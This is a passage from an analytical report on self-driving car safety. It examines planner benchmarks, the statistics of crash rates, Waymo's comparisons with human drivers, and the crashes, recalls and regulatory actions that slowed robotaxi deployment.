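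Patiño Idarraga and colleagues then added a safety guard to TransFuser v6, without retraining it. The guard checks each command against five hand-written rules, such as keeping enough distance to stop for an obstacle on the planned path, and changes the command only if it breaks one. With the guard, the share of altered routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3% to 3.0%, the share with a fixed-object collision fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and the success rate rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. The driving score rose only from 79.5 to 80.0, because the guarded car more often drove too slowly or ran out of time.

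A drive with a collision can get a higher driving score than one with a cautious stop. If hitting a pedestrian halves the score, a car that hits someone and then finishes the route gets 50, while one that stops for a blocked road 40% of the way along and waits until time runs out gets at most 40. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues therefore suggest that benchmarks treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. On Bench2Drive's familiar routes, their guard lowered the driving score from 94.5 to 89, so a team that wanted to top that leaderboard would leave it out. Part of that drop reflects a real drawback, since a robotaxi that stops too readily also causes trouble.

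Results from real recordings of rare situations agree with those from simulations, but the evidence is weaker. Yang and colleagues' planner chose the right manoeuvre in 80.14% of ordinary test scenes but only 65.47% on average across six sets of difficult ones. It did worst on scenes that depended on reading traffic signs (56.88%) and next worst in rain or snow (59.72%). Each set has only about 100 scenes, so these two figures are uncertain by about ±10 percentage points.

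Sun and colleagues examined 151 scenes from WOD-E2E. Annotators compared each planned trajectory with the human driver's and judged whether the difference introduced a new threat, using 32 categories based largely on California's handbook for drivers. The planner Poutine added at least one threat in 65% of its trajectories, and the planner RAP did so in 51%. Poutine added threats more often even though it had a lower ADE, meaning its trajectories were closer on average to the human driver's. Even among the trajectories with the highest Rater Feedback Scores, 40% added a threat.

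The annotators were told to flag any plausible future risk, so these percentages are not crash rates. About a third of Poutine's trajectories had a problem that counts only as low-quality driving. The annotators flagged collision threats in 17% of Poutine's trajectories and 9% of RAP's. The scenes were also chosen to be difficult, and Sun and colleagues had to rebuild Poutine because its developers had not released the code.

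In the same paper, Sun and colleagues compared the scenes where five leading planners scored zero on NAVSIM and found that the sets for different planners overlapped by only 17% to 44%. They conclude that the metric is a poor guide to which scenes are difficult. Another possible explanation is that different planners fail in different scenes, in which case a list of hard scenes made for one planner would miss many of another's failures.

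### The case for benchmarks

The main defence of benchmarks is that they don't have to predict crash rates to be useful for comparing methods. Every team tests on the same scenes, can repeat the test cheaply and puts nobody in danger. Without public benchmarks, outside researchers would have to rely mostly on each company's account of its own tests. Gerstenecker and colleagues make this argument for CARLA and say they don't claim that their results transfer to real roads. Their paired routes give good evidence about causes because only one thing differs within each pair, which would be very hard to arrange in a road test.

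Benchmarks have also improved in response to criticism. Blind planners, which get no view of the road, rivalled the best systems on nuScenes but score well below most camera-based planners on NAVSIM version 1. A network that knows only the car's own state scores 65.6 there, and a planner that holds a constant speed scores 20.6, while most planners with cameras score above 83.

Benchmarks are less reliable for choosing among the best planners. Bench2Drive clearly separates the weakest planners in the *Fail2Drive* study from the strongest. But among the three strongest that use real sensor inputs, it ranks HiP-AD first, SimLingo second and TransFuser++ third, while overall performance on altered routes gives the reverse order. Their Bench2Drive scores lie within 2.6 points of each other, so a small lead on that benchmark is weak evidence that one planner is better than another.

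### What a benchmark would need to predict crashes

Benchmark scores don't convert sensibly into failure rates on the road. NAVSIM's 12,146 four-second scenes add up to about 13.5 hours, and DiffusionDrive produced 653 zero-score plans in them. If each were a catastrophe, there would be one every 74 seconds. A car that used DiffusionDrive would probably do much better than that, because NAVSIM selects difficult moments and makes the car follow each plan for four seconds without correcting it. A robotaxi may also have a separate layer that rejects dangerous plans, as Waymo's does. No simple correction factor would fix the estimate, because selecting difficult moments inflates the failure rate, while other traffic in NAVSIM doesn't react to the car, which can hide failures.

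A prediction would need to know how often each situation occurs. If a car meets situation $k$ on average $f_k$ times per mile and crashes with probability $p_k$ each time, then

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_k f_k\,p_k$$

Benchmarks roughly estimate $p_k$ in simulation but usually don't estimate $f_k$. Suppose planner A crashes in 1 of 100,000 ordinary hazards and half of all odd ones, while planner B crashes in 1 of 10,000 ordinary hazards and a tenth of the odd ones. In this hypothetical example, ordinary hazards occur once per 1,000 miles.

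| How often odd hazards occur | Planner A: miles per crash | Planner B: miles per crash |
|---|---|---|
| Once per million miles | 2 million | 5 million |
| Once per 100 million miles | 67 million | 10 million |

Planner B is safer if odd hazards are fairly common, and planner A is much safer if they are very rare. On a benchmark with 100 routes of each kind, both planners would most likely get a perfect score on ordinary hazards and B would do far better on odd ones, no matter how common odd hazards are in real driving. The benchmark would need many thousands more runs to detect A's advantage on ordinary hazards, which makes A safer when odd ones are very rare.

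The list of situations would also have to be nearly complete, which is doubtful if the tail is heavy. The simulated sensors and other road users would have to behave enough like real ones for $p_k$ to carry over to real roads. Crashes would need to be weighted by severity, because scraping a bumper and dragging a pedestrian both count as collisions. The test would also have to include everything else that affects the outcome on the road, including backup systems and remote helpers, such as those who wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus.

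To test whether benchmark scores predict crash rates, someone would have to score several deployed systems on the same benchmark and compare the scores with crash rates measured over enough miles to tell the systems apart. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for any of these benchmarks. It would be hard to do because companies rarely submit their production software to public tests, and few have driven enough driverless miles to have a reliable crash rate.

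## Measuring safety on the road: miles, crashes and confidence

The natural measure of a fleet's safety is how often its cars harm people, for example the number of injury crashes per million miles. This rate has to be reported with the conditions in which the fleet drove, because one injury crash per million miles would be a good record in the centre of San Francisco but might be a poor one on quiet suburban streets.

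Safety in this sense is different from reliability and legality, though people often confuse them. A robotaxi that stops whenever it is unsure may be unreliable without injuring anybody. A car can safely cross a solid line to get round a parked lorry, or keep to the speed limit and still pass a school dangerously fast. Repairing one defect, as Cruise did with its collision software, removes one source of harm but doesn't show how much harm the others cause.

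### Miles needed without a death

Suppose that deaths occur independently at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile. The chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. A company with a clean record can claim with 95% confidence that its rate is below $\lambda$ if a fleet with that rate would have been this lucky at most one time in 20:

$$e^{-\lambda n}\le 0.05 \quad\text{or}\quad n\ge\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

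Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied an almost identical formula to US roads, using the human rates for 2013:

| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million |

A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies can't prove by test driving alone, before launching a service, that their cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can collect evidence about them far sooner.

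These distances are minimums because they assume a perfect record. With one death, the company would need 435 million miles, and with three, 711 million.

It takes longer still to show that cars are better than people by a modest margin. If $\lambda_h$ is the human rate and $\lambda_a$ the true rate of the self-driving cars, a common approximation is

$$n=\lambda_a\left(\frac{1.645}{\lambda_h-\lambda_a}\right)^2$$

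For cars with 20% fewer deaths, this formula gives about 5 billion miles, the figure that *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) attributes to RAND. The same paper objects that such models use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is sound, because for cars with 80% fewer deaths the formula gives 78 million miles, which is less than a fleet would need even with no deaths.

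Other critics disagree with RAND about what to count. Driverless Future argues that the right unit is the fatal crash, since one crash can kill several people. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes, so the correction adds only about 9% to the required distance. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggests counting all crashes, which would take about a million miles. He reasons that seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal when cars drive themselves.

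That shortcut works only if self-driving cars have the same mix of crashes as human drivers, and they don't. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports on driverless cars with a national sample of crashes by human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of the driverless crashes as of the human ones. The ratio of crashes to deaths may therefore be higher or lower for driverless cars.

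### Why disengagements are a poor substitute

When most test cars still had safety drivers, journalists and companies often compared self-driving systems by disengagements per mile. A disengagement occurs when the system hands over control or the human takes it. For years, California required companies to report them.

The average number of miles between safety-driver takeovers depends heavily on where the car drives and what the company tells its drivers. Suppose company A tests on crowded streets and asks its drivers to intervene early. In 100,000 miles, they take control 50 times and prevent one crash. Company B tests on quiet roads and asks its drivers to wait. Over the same distance, they take control five times and prevent three crashes. Company B averages ten times as many miles per takeover, though without them its system would have crashed three times as often as company A's, on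 much easier roads.

A company can also improve its disengagement rate by telling drivers to intervene later, which makes the testing more dangerous. The fatal Uber drive in Tempe would count as one disengagement at most, the same as a needlessly cautious takeover. The public most needs a measure of safety once the company removes the safety driver, but disengagements can't be counted then because nobody is in the car to take over.

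Disengagements are still useful inside a company. Engineers can work out what the car would have done without the intervention, and they learn much more from a takeover that prevented a crash than from the total number of disengagements.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo is the only company with enough public data for a direct comparison. Its latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts every qualifying crash regardless of fault:

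| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85–99%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79–85%) |

The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. The confidence intervals, calculated from those counts, assume that crashes follow a Poisson distribution and that the human crash rate is known exactly. They therefore account for chance variation in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human crash rate. Waymo uses a closely related method for its own intervals.

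The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is based on three crashes. Waymo leaves a case out of this category if it has not yet obtained the police report, and two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction to 91%.

To build the human baseline, Waymo's researchers took police crash records and estimates of miles driven from the areas where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. For the any-injury outcome, they also corrected for the 32% of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police.

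The comparison also depends on whether the benchmark counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 US police recorded about 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, since most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi fleet counts each of its own cars that crashes, so Waymo compares itself with the rate for vehicles. Using the rate for crashes would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

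Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. Front-to-rear collisions made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

### Insurance claims and an outside analysis

Police often don't attend minor crashes, but people who want compensation have a reason to file a claim. The insurer Swiss Re therefore worked with Waymo to compare liability claims. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims. A follow-up over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Liability claims reflect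 fault better than crash counts do, but they also depend on how insurers settle disputes.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. It removed duplicates from the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024, leaving 977 incidents. About a quarter of those were not real crashes, happened off public roads or happened while a human was driving.

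The three researchers then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 crashes and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, 64 of which involved Waymo cars without a human driver.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. That is 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. The injury crash rate was 81% lower. Waymo's cars almost never ran into the back of another vehicle. Other drivers rear-ended them 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. News reports repeated this last result, but it could be chance, because its interval runs from 65% less often to 3% more often.

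Both analyses favor Waymo, but Waymo's human baseline for San Francisco, 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, is more than five times the 1.27 used by Teoh and colleagues. Part of the gap arises because Waymo corrects for unreported injuries and gives extra weight to dense districts. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo's cars did not drive during the study.

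Waymo's current San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 47% below the lower baseline, compared with 90% below the higher one. The 47% figure understates Waymo's advantage, because its count includes injuries so slight that nobody would normally call the police. Teoh and colleagues excluded those injuries and found a rate 76% below the human one. Waymo has a lower rate than human drivers in each comparison, but how much lower in San Francisco depends heavily on which drivers it is compared with.

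### Disputes over the comparison

**The average driver is a low standard for safety.** Human crash rates include drunk, distracted and reckless driving. Streetsblog USA (2026) considers the human standard far too low. Teoh and colleagues write that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a service "safe". Waymo replies that its comparison measures the change from current driving. That comparison suits a city deciding whether more robotaxis would mean fewer injuries, but it is less useful to a family whose alternative is a sober, attentive driver. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated in the same way.

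Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) suspect that the result mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking, because many human-driven cars are old and lack it. Waymo says such braking prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which are about a quarter of all crashes, so it would account for a reduction of roughly an eighth. In the 25.3-million-mile claims study, Waymo's advantage also shrank only slightly, to 86% and 90%, when its cars were compared with those from model years 2018 to 2021.

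**Robotaxis may drive on easier roads.** Weighting by location corrects for much of this difference, but not for weather or time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. It is unclear whether the remaining error favors Waymo or human drivers. In the IIHS study, 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, and night driving is generally riskier. But nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo compares only surface streets, so its headline percentages don't cover the freeway construction zones that led to a recall.

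The correction for unreported crashes could be wrong, because it relies on a national estimate of 32% and reporting habits may differ between cities. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries use no correction.

Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in injury severity between driverless and human crashes. Scaling up the IIHS injury rate to match Jang's figures for occupied cars would reduce Waymo's advantage from 81% to roughly 71%. This adjustment is rough because Jang's sample also includes other companies. Waymo's strongest counterargument is that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

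Waymo's total includes miles driven by many software versions, some of them years old. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that most of the miles are recent. Its results have also been steady. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes at 170 million miles and again at 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

That steadiness offers limited reassurance, because each total includes all the earlier miles. If the injury rate had doubled during the latest 51 million miles, the reported reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%. Separate figures for each quarter would give better warning of a bad update, even with wide confidence intervals.

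Waymo produced much of the evidence, and its employees chose the outcomes and built the baseline. In June 2025 the company changed its public site to focus on the most severe outcomes, where its lead is large, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). But it still offers the data on minor crashes for download, and outsiders can repeat the calculation from federal reports. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), an earlier version of the analysis, also went through peer review.

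They still depend on Waymo for the mileage and the crash descriptions, as IIHS did. Jang found that the companies' descriptions often leave out relevant facts. Of 512 crashes in which another part of the report named a police agency, a language model judged 240 not worth reporting to the police, and almost none of those 240 descriptions mentioned the police. Similar omissions may have led Teoh and colleagues to miss some crashes. But even if they had missed as many as they found, Waymo's rate would still be 37% below the human rate.

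There are too few deaths for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Waymo accepts this and does not report deaths separately. In the IIHS baseline, human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, a human fleet would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash, so the absence of fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million miles was weak evidence that its cars were safer.

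At the same human rate, 271 million miles would be expected to produce six fatal involvements, and Waymo could claim a lower rate with 95% confidence if it had at most one. The low number of serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely but doesn't establish it. If a heavy tail of rare events causes much of the remaining danger, as Koopman suspects, one new kind of failure could also quickly change that assessment.

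### Tesla's robotaxis and other operators

Tesla began carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate for the service that can be compared with Waymo's, because federal rules require operators to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS crash data also end in 2024, before Tesla's service opened.

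Tesla's best-known safety figures come from customers' cars with a driver supervising, so they measure the software and the driver together. Suppose the software alone would crash once per 100,000 miles and drivers prevent 95% of those crashes. Together they would crash only once per 2 million miles, but without the driver, crashes would be 20 times as frequent.

A different mix of roads can also create an advantage out of nothing. In this invented example, the system and human drivers are equally safe on each type of road:

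| | Crashes per million miles | Share of the system's miles | Share of human miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 0.5 | 70% | 30% |
| City streets | 3 | 30% | 70% |
| Overall rate | | 1.25 | 2.25 |

The system seems to have 44% fewer crashes only because it drives more on freeways. Raw crash counts can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that Tesla accounts for most federal crash reports on driver assistance, but this reflects the size of its fleet more than its risk per mile.

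Tesla could settle much of this fairly quickly by publishing driverless miles by city and month. The IIHS human rate is 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, so about 2 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show that a fleet's rate was lower.

Waymo's results don't show how other companies' driverless cars perform. IIHS counted 41 crashes of driverless Cruise cars that a person might have reported to the police. Cruise drove about five million miles, and even if all of them were driverless, its rate was about 8 crashes per million miles, double the average human rate in the IIHS study. This estimate is crude, and Cruise drove mostly in dense parts of San Francisco, which could explain part of the difference.

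### A low injury rate and a law broken repeatedly

Waymo's cars kept illegally passing stopped school buses while the company reported that its cars had a far lower injury rate than human drivers. Both can be true because most of these passes hurt nobody, so they barely affect the injury rate.

Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles and illegally passes 100 school buses, and one pass in 1,000 seriously injures a child. The passes would add 0.1 serious injuries on average. At Waymo's reported rate, the fleet would have about 1.1 serious-injury crashes from all other causes, compared with about 21 for human drivers over the same distance. Including the passes would reduce the fleet's safety advantage over human drivers from 95% to 94%. Detecting an increase this small from injury data alone would take roughly 30 billion miles, whereas a school district can detect the violations within weeks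 from its bus cameras.

The injury rate is the better evidence of whether replacing human miles with Waymo's miles reduces total harm. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, argued in Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data and not on "a single viral video". But an average doesn't show who bears the remaining risk. A fleet could injure fewer people overall and still expose children at bus stops to a danger that a careful driver would not.

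The violations show that the cars lacked a specific, legally required skill, but they don't show that the fleet is more dangerous than human drivers. Koopman, whom Infobae also cites, warns that overall safety statistics can work as publicity that plays down such cases. A regulator can accept Waymo's injury figures and still order the company to make its cars stop for school buses, because a good average doesn't justify leaving a known and correctable danger in place.

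## What slowed deployment

Although Waymo's cars had a low injury rate, California's DMV barred them from the state's freeways on 11 November 2026 because they kept driving into construction zones. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states the same day. Many other delays have no such clear cause. Apple and Ford, for example, both gave up on driverless cars without a crash like those in Tempe and San Francisco.

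### Forecasts and outcomes

| Company | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Google, which began what is now Waymo | In 2012: available to ordinary people within five years | Driverless rides open to the public in Phoenix from October 2020 |
| Ford | In 2016: robotaxis in high volume in 2021 | Closed its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 without a public driverless service |
| General Motors | In 2017: large fleets in several dense cities in 2019 | First paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022; service stopped in 2023 |
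| Waymo | In 2018: up to 20,000 Jaguar cars in the early 2020s, enough for a million trips a day | About 4,000 cars in October 2026 |
| Tesla | In 2019: over a million robotaxis in 2020 | First passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee aboard |

General Motors' president, Dan Ammann, said the company would be ready to launch a self-driving ride-sharing service in 2019 "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to The Drive's *GM Wants to Launch a Full-Scale Autonomous Ride-Sharing Service in 2019*. He also told investors that passenger safety would determine when GM removed the human driver, as Fortune (2017) reported. In July 2019 Ammann, by then head of Cruise, postponed the launch past the end of the year. He wrote in a blog post, quoted by The Gazette, that Cruise would be "significantly increasing our testing and validation miles". Cruise had not had a serious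 crash, so this delay came from its own judgement that the cars weren't ready.

Elon Musk's forecasts for Tesla are less informative. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in June 2016 he expected it in less than two. In most years from 2018 to 2023, he expected it by the end of that year or the next. A forecast that is postponed about as fast as time passes gives almost no information about when the technology will arrive.

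Predicted deployment dates are a poor baseline for measuring delay. Most came from companies that wanted to attract investors, customers or engineers, and a missed date may only mean that the prediction was unrealistic. To estimate how much a failure delayed deployment, one must compare what the company did with what it would have done without the failure.

### The scale of service in late 2026

The forecasts were wrong about timing, but driverless taxis are now a substantial business. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Bloomberg estimates that it has more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In September, Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data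 (cited in Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

Those figures imply at most about 24 rides per car per day in California. Waymo's 2018 forecast of a million daily trips with 20,000 cars implied 50, so it overestimated both the number of cars and how many trips each would make.

Waymo's next targets are also ambitious. Stumpf cites a Semafor report that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Waymo's recall in late November covered about 4,500 cars. If that was close to the whole fleet, Waymo would need to add about 3,500 cars in five weeks to reach the first target.

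Tesla remains far behind Musk's forecasts. In July 2025 he expected its robotaxis to be available to about half the US population by the end of that year, which did not happen. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox opened a free service in Las Vegas in September 2025, using vehicles that have no steering wheel. It had only about 50 of these vehicles at the time.

Chinese companies operate on a scale closer to Waymo's. Baidu reported that its Apollo Go service gave more than 250,000 fully driverless rides in a week in October 2025, and Pony.ai planned to expand from about 1,000 robotaxis at the end of 2025 to 3,000 a year later. These are the companies' own figures. Because they are a year old and the market is growing fast, they probably understate the Chinese fleets of late 2026.

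### Uber: a nine-month halt and a later sale

After a failure, a regulator may suspend the company's permit, or the company may stop the service. Investors may withdraw, or the public may turn against the service. Engineers may also add testing before they remove the driver, or restrict the cars to a narrower operational design domain. The effect ranges from a delay of days to the end of the programme.

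About a week after the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. Uber had already stopped its road tests. It closed its Arizona operation in May 2018 and did not return to public roads until that December, in Pittsburgh. The crash halted Uber's road testing for about nine months, and the restart was slow.

Uber's self-driving unit still attracted investors after the crash. In April 2019, Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to invest $1 billion in the unit, valuing it at $7.25 billion. In December 2020, almost 33 months after the crash, Uber transferred the unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora.

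The pandemic better explains the timing of that sale. It had cut deeply into Uber's ride-hailing business, and the company had laid off about a quarter of its staff and needed to stop losing money. The crash may still have mattered, since a unit that had kept testing through 2018 might have been closer to earning revenue and harder to give up. But the 2019 investment is strong evidence that the crash alone had not stopped investors from funding the unit.

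The work also continued under its new owner, Aurora, which now runs driverless lorries. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to add 200 by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on US highways by 2030, though the 2030 figure deserves the same scepticism as the older forecasts.

### Cruise: a suspended permit, then lost funding

Three weeks after the San Francisco crash, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave four grounds: the cars were not safe for public operation, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, its conduct made testing an unreasonable risk, and public safety required an immediate suspension. The order cited both the cars' behaviour and the company's, so it doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough. Cruise kept its permit to test with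 a safety driver, but it then voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in other states as well.

After the crash, General Motors cut its spending on Cruise, and Cruise laid off about a quarter of its staff (Krisher 2024, *GM to retreat from robotaxis*). General Motors said it was still committed to a relaunch, and Cruise resumed tests in Houston and other cities. But in December 2024, General Motors ended the funding. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, blamed "the considerable time and expense required to scale a robotaxi business" and growing competition (Mathews 2024, *General Motors to stop funding its Cruise robotaxi business*).

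She did not blame the crash, and Cruise's finances partly support her. Krisher reports that Cruise had accumulated more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016, on less than $500 million in revenue. General Motors had once planned for Cruise to earn $1 billion a year by 2025. Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024) adds that General Motors was scaling back its plans for electric cars, which suggests a broader effort to save money.

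General Motors' stated reasons were partly results of the crash. Waymo expanded during the nearly 14 months in which Cruise had no driverless service, so the suspension made the market more competitive for Cruise. It also meant that Cruise would have had to rebuild its service before it could grow. Most plausibly, Cruise's losses made it vulnerable, and the crash and the company's handling of it led General Motors to give up on Cruise's robotaxis sooner. Nobody can say how much sooner, because General Motors might have given up on them in 2025 or 2026 anyway.

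### Waymo: freeways and San Antonio

Waymo was slow to offer freeway rides, and much of the delay came before any failure on the road. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said in Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that the company had aimed for freeways since 2009. *Waymo will now drive on Bay Area freeways and in San José* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) reports that Waymo gave employees and their guests freeway rides for more than a year before opening them to customers in November 2025. The company also staged rare events, such as cars flipping over, on private tracks.

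When Waymo launched its freeway service, Mykel Kochenderfer, who directs a laboratory at Stanford, warned that "an early accident could really delay the deployment of these systems" (quoted in IBTimes UK, *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways*, 2025). Waymo later lost access to freeways, although no collision had been reported in the construction zones.

Waymo first stopped carrying customers on freeways by its own choice, in May 2026. It resumed on 29 July, beginning in Phoenix (Holt, 2026, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*). Phoenix riders had therefore been without the service for about ten weeks. During the break, Waymo upgraded its software, ran simulations and tested how its cars react to construction zones.

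These changes did not solve the problem. Waymo had recorded 13 entries into closed construction zones over 38 days in the spring. According to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026), 11 cars entered closed freeway lanes in the roughly six weeks after 1 October. The rate per freeway mile may have improved if the cars drove more of those miles in autumn, but about as many people might still have encountered a robotaxi in their work zone.

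On 6 November, Waymo next narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the conditions under which they could drive, to keep them away from freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove through coned-off sections. The DMV issued its ban on 11 November.

Waymo told FOX Business in May that its cars passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day (*Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*). At that volume, 11 such entries in six weeks are about one in every 38,000 passes. But most of those zones were presumably on city streets, and the rate would be much higher on freeways alone. The DMV was also concerned about the possible consequences, since construction crews work on foot in the closed lanes.

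The DMV's freeway ban on Waymo is a much lighter sanction than Cruise's suspension. The agency's 2026 rules let it restrict freeway driving without stopping Waymo's city service. The ban covers driverless tests as well as rides, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo must show that its cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards before the ban is lifted. The requirement includes emergency vehicles because a Waymo car had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

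The commercial cost of suspending freeway rides is hard to estimate. Waymo offered them in only five of its service areas, but by Bloomberg's estimates those five had about 85% of its cars. Most rides there probably didn't need a freeway. Koopman told The New York Times that airports are the main problem because they account for "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock", according to WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026).

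The pause in San Antonio after the April flood had a much smaller effect. By September, San Antonio was on Herger's list of cities with a commercial service, with dozens of cars, probably under 3% of the fleet. But the underlying weakness has persisted. In November, heavy rain stranded Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the company paused service until conditions improved, according to *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S.* (Anderson, 2026). Such pauses may last only hours, but they recur with the weather and leave people without a ride when they may want one most.

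### Argo AI and Apple

Argo AI and Apple both ended their self-driving programs without having had a crash comparable to Uber's or Cruise's. Ford and Volkswagen jointly funded Argo AI, which tested cars in several cities. Ford closed it in October 2022 and wrote off $2.7 billion. Krisher reports that Ford did not expect Argo to make a profit for a number of years. Apple worked on a car for about a decade, never offered it to the public, and ended the project in February 2024.

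These two cases show that a programme can close without a serious crash, but Uber's and Cruise's programmes might still have continued if their crashes had not happened. Four closures are too few for a statistical comparison, especially since Tesla continued its programme despite many fatal crashes in cars using its driver-assistance system.

The two cases don't rule out rare inputs as a cause either. Argo AI's cars could drive in ordinary traffic, but the company still expected years of expensive work before it could earn money, and part of that work would have been preparing the cars for unusual situations. Ford's stated reason was financial, but a car that needed less of that preparation would have been cheaper to finish. The public accounts don't separate this cost from the cost of vehicles, sensors, maps and staff.

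### Public trust before and after crashes

The motoring club AAA regularly asks about 1,000 people in the US whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car:

| Survey | Afraid (%) | Recent events |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 63 | |
| April 2018 | 73 | Fatal crashes in Tempe and Mountain View in March |
| Early 2019 | 71 | |
| Early 2022 | 55 | |
| Early 2023 | 68 | |
| Early 2024 | 66 | Cruise crash in October 2023 |
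| Early 2025 | 61 | |

The 10-point increase in 2018 is larger than sampling error would explain, since samples of 1,000 could differ by about 4 points by chance. But a fatal Uber crash and a fatal Tesla crash occurred within five days of each other, so the survey can't separate their effects.

The Cruise crash had no visible effect on fear of self-driving cars in the national survey. Fear rose by 13 points in the year before the crash and was slightly lower three months after it. Perhaps people who were already afraid could not become much more afraid, or perhaps the crash changed opinion mainly in San Francisco, where a change would barely affect a national result.

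It is also unclear whether fear slows deployment directly. Even if two-thirds of adults won't ride, the remaining third are many more customers than a few thousand cars can serve. Waymo had its busiest month in California in September 2026, after recalls and pauses that spring. Distrust more plausibly slows deployment through politics, when residents, unions and local officials press regulators to act. Baron quotes the state senator Dave Cortese, who said before the freeway launch that Waymo was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding so quickly. The DMV imposed its ban a year later, but cited the cars' behaviour, not public opinion.

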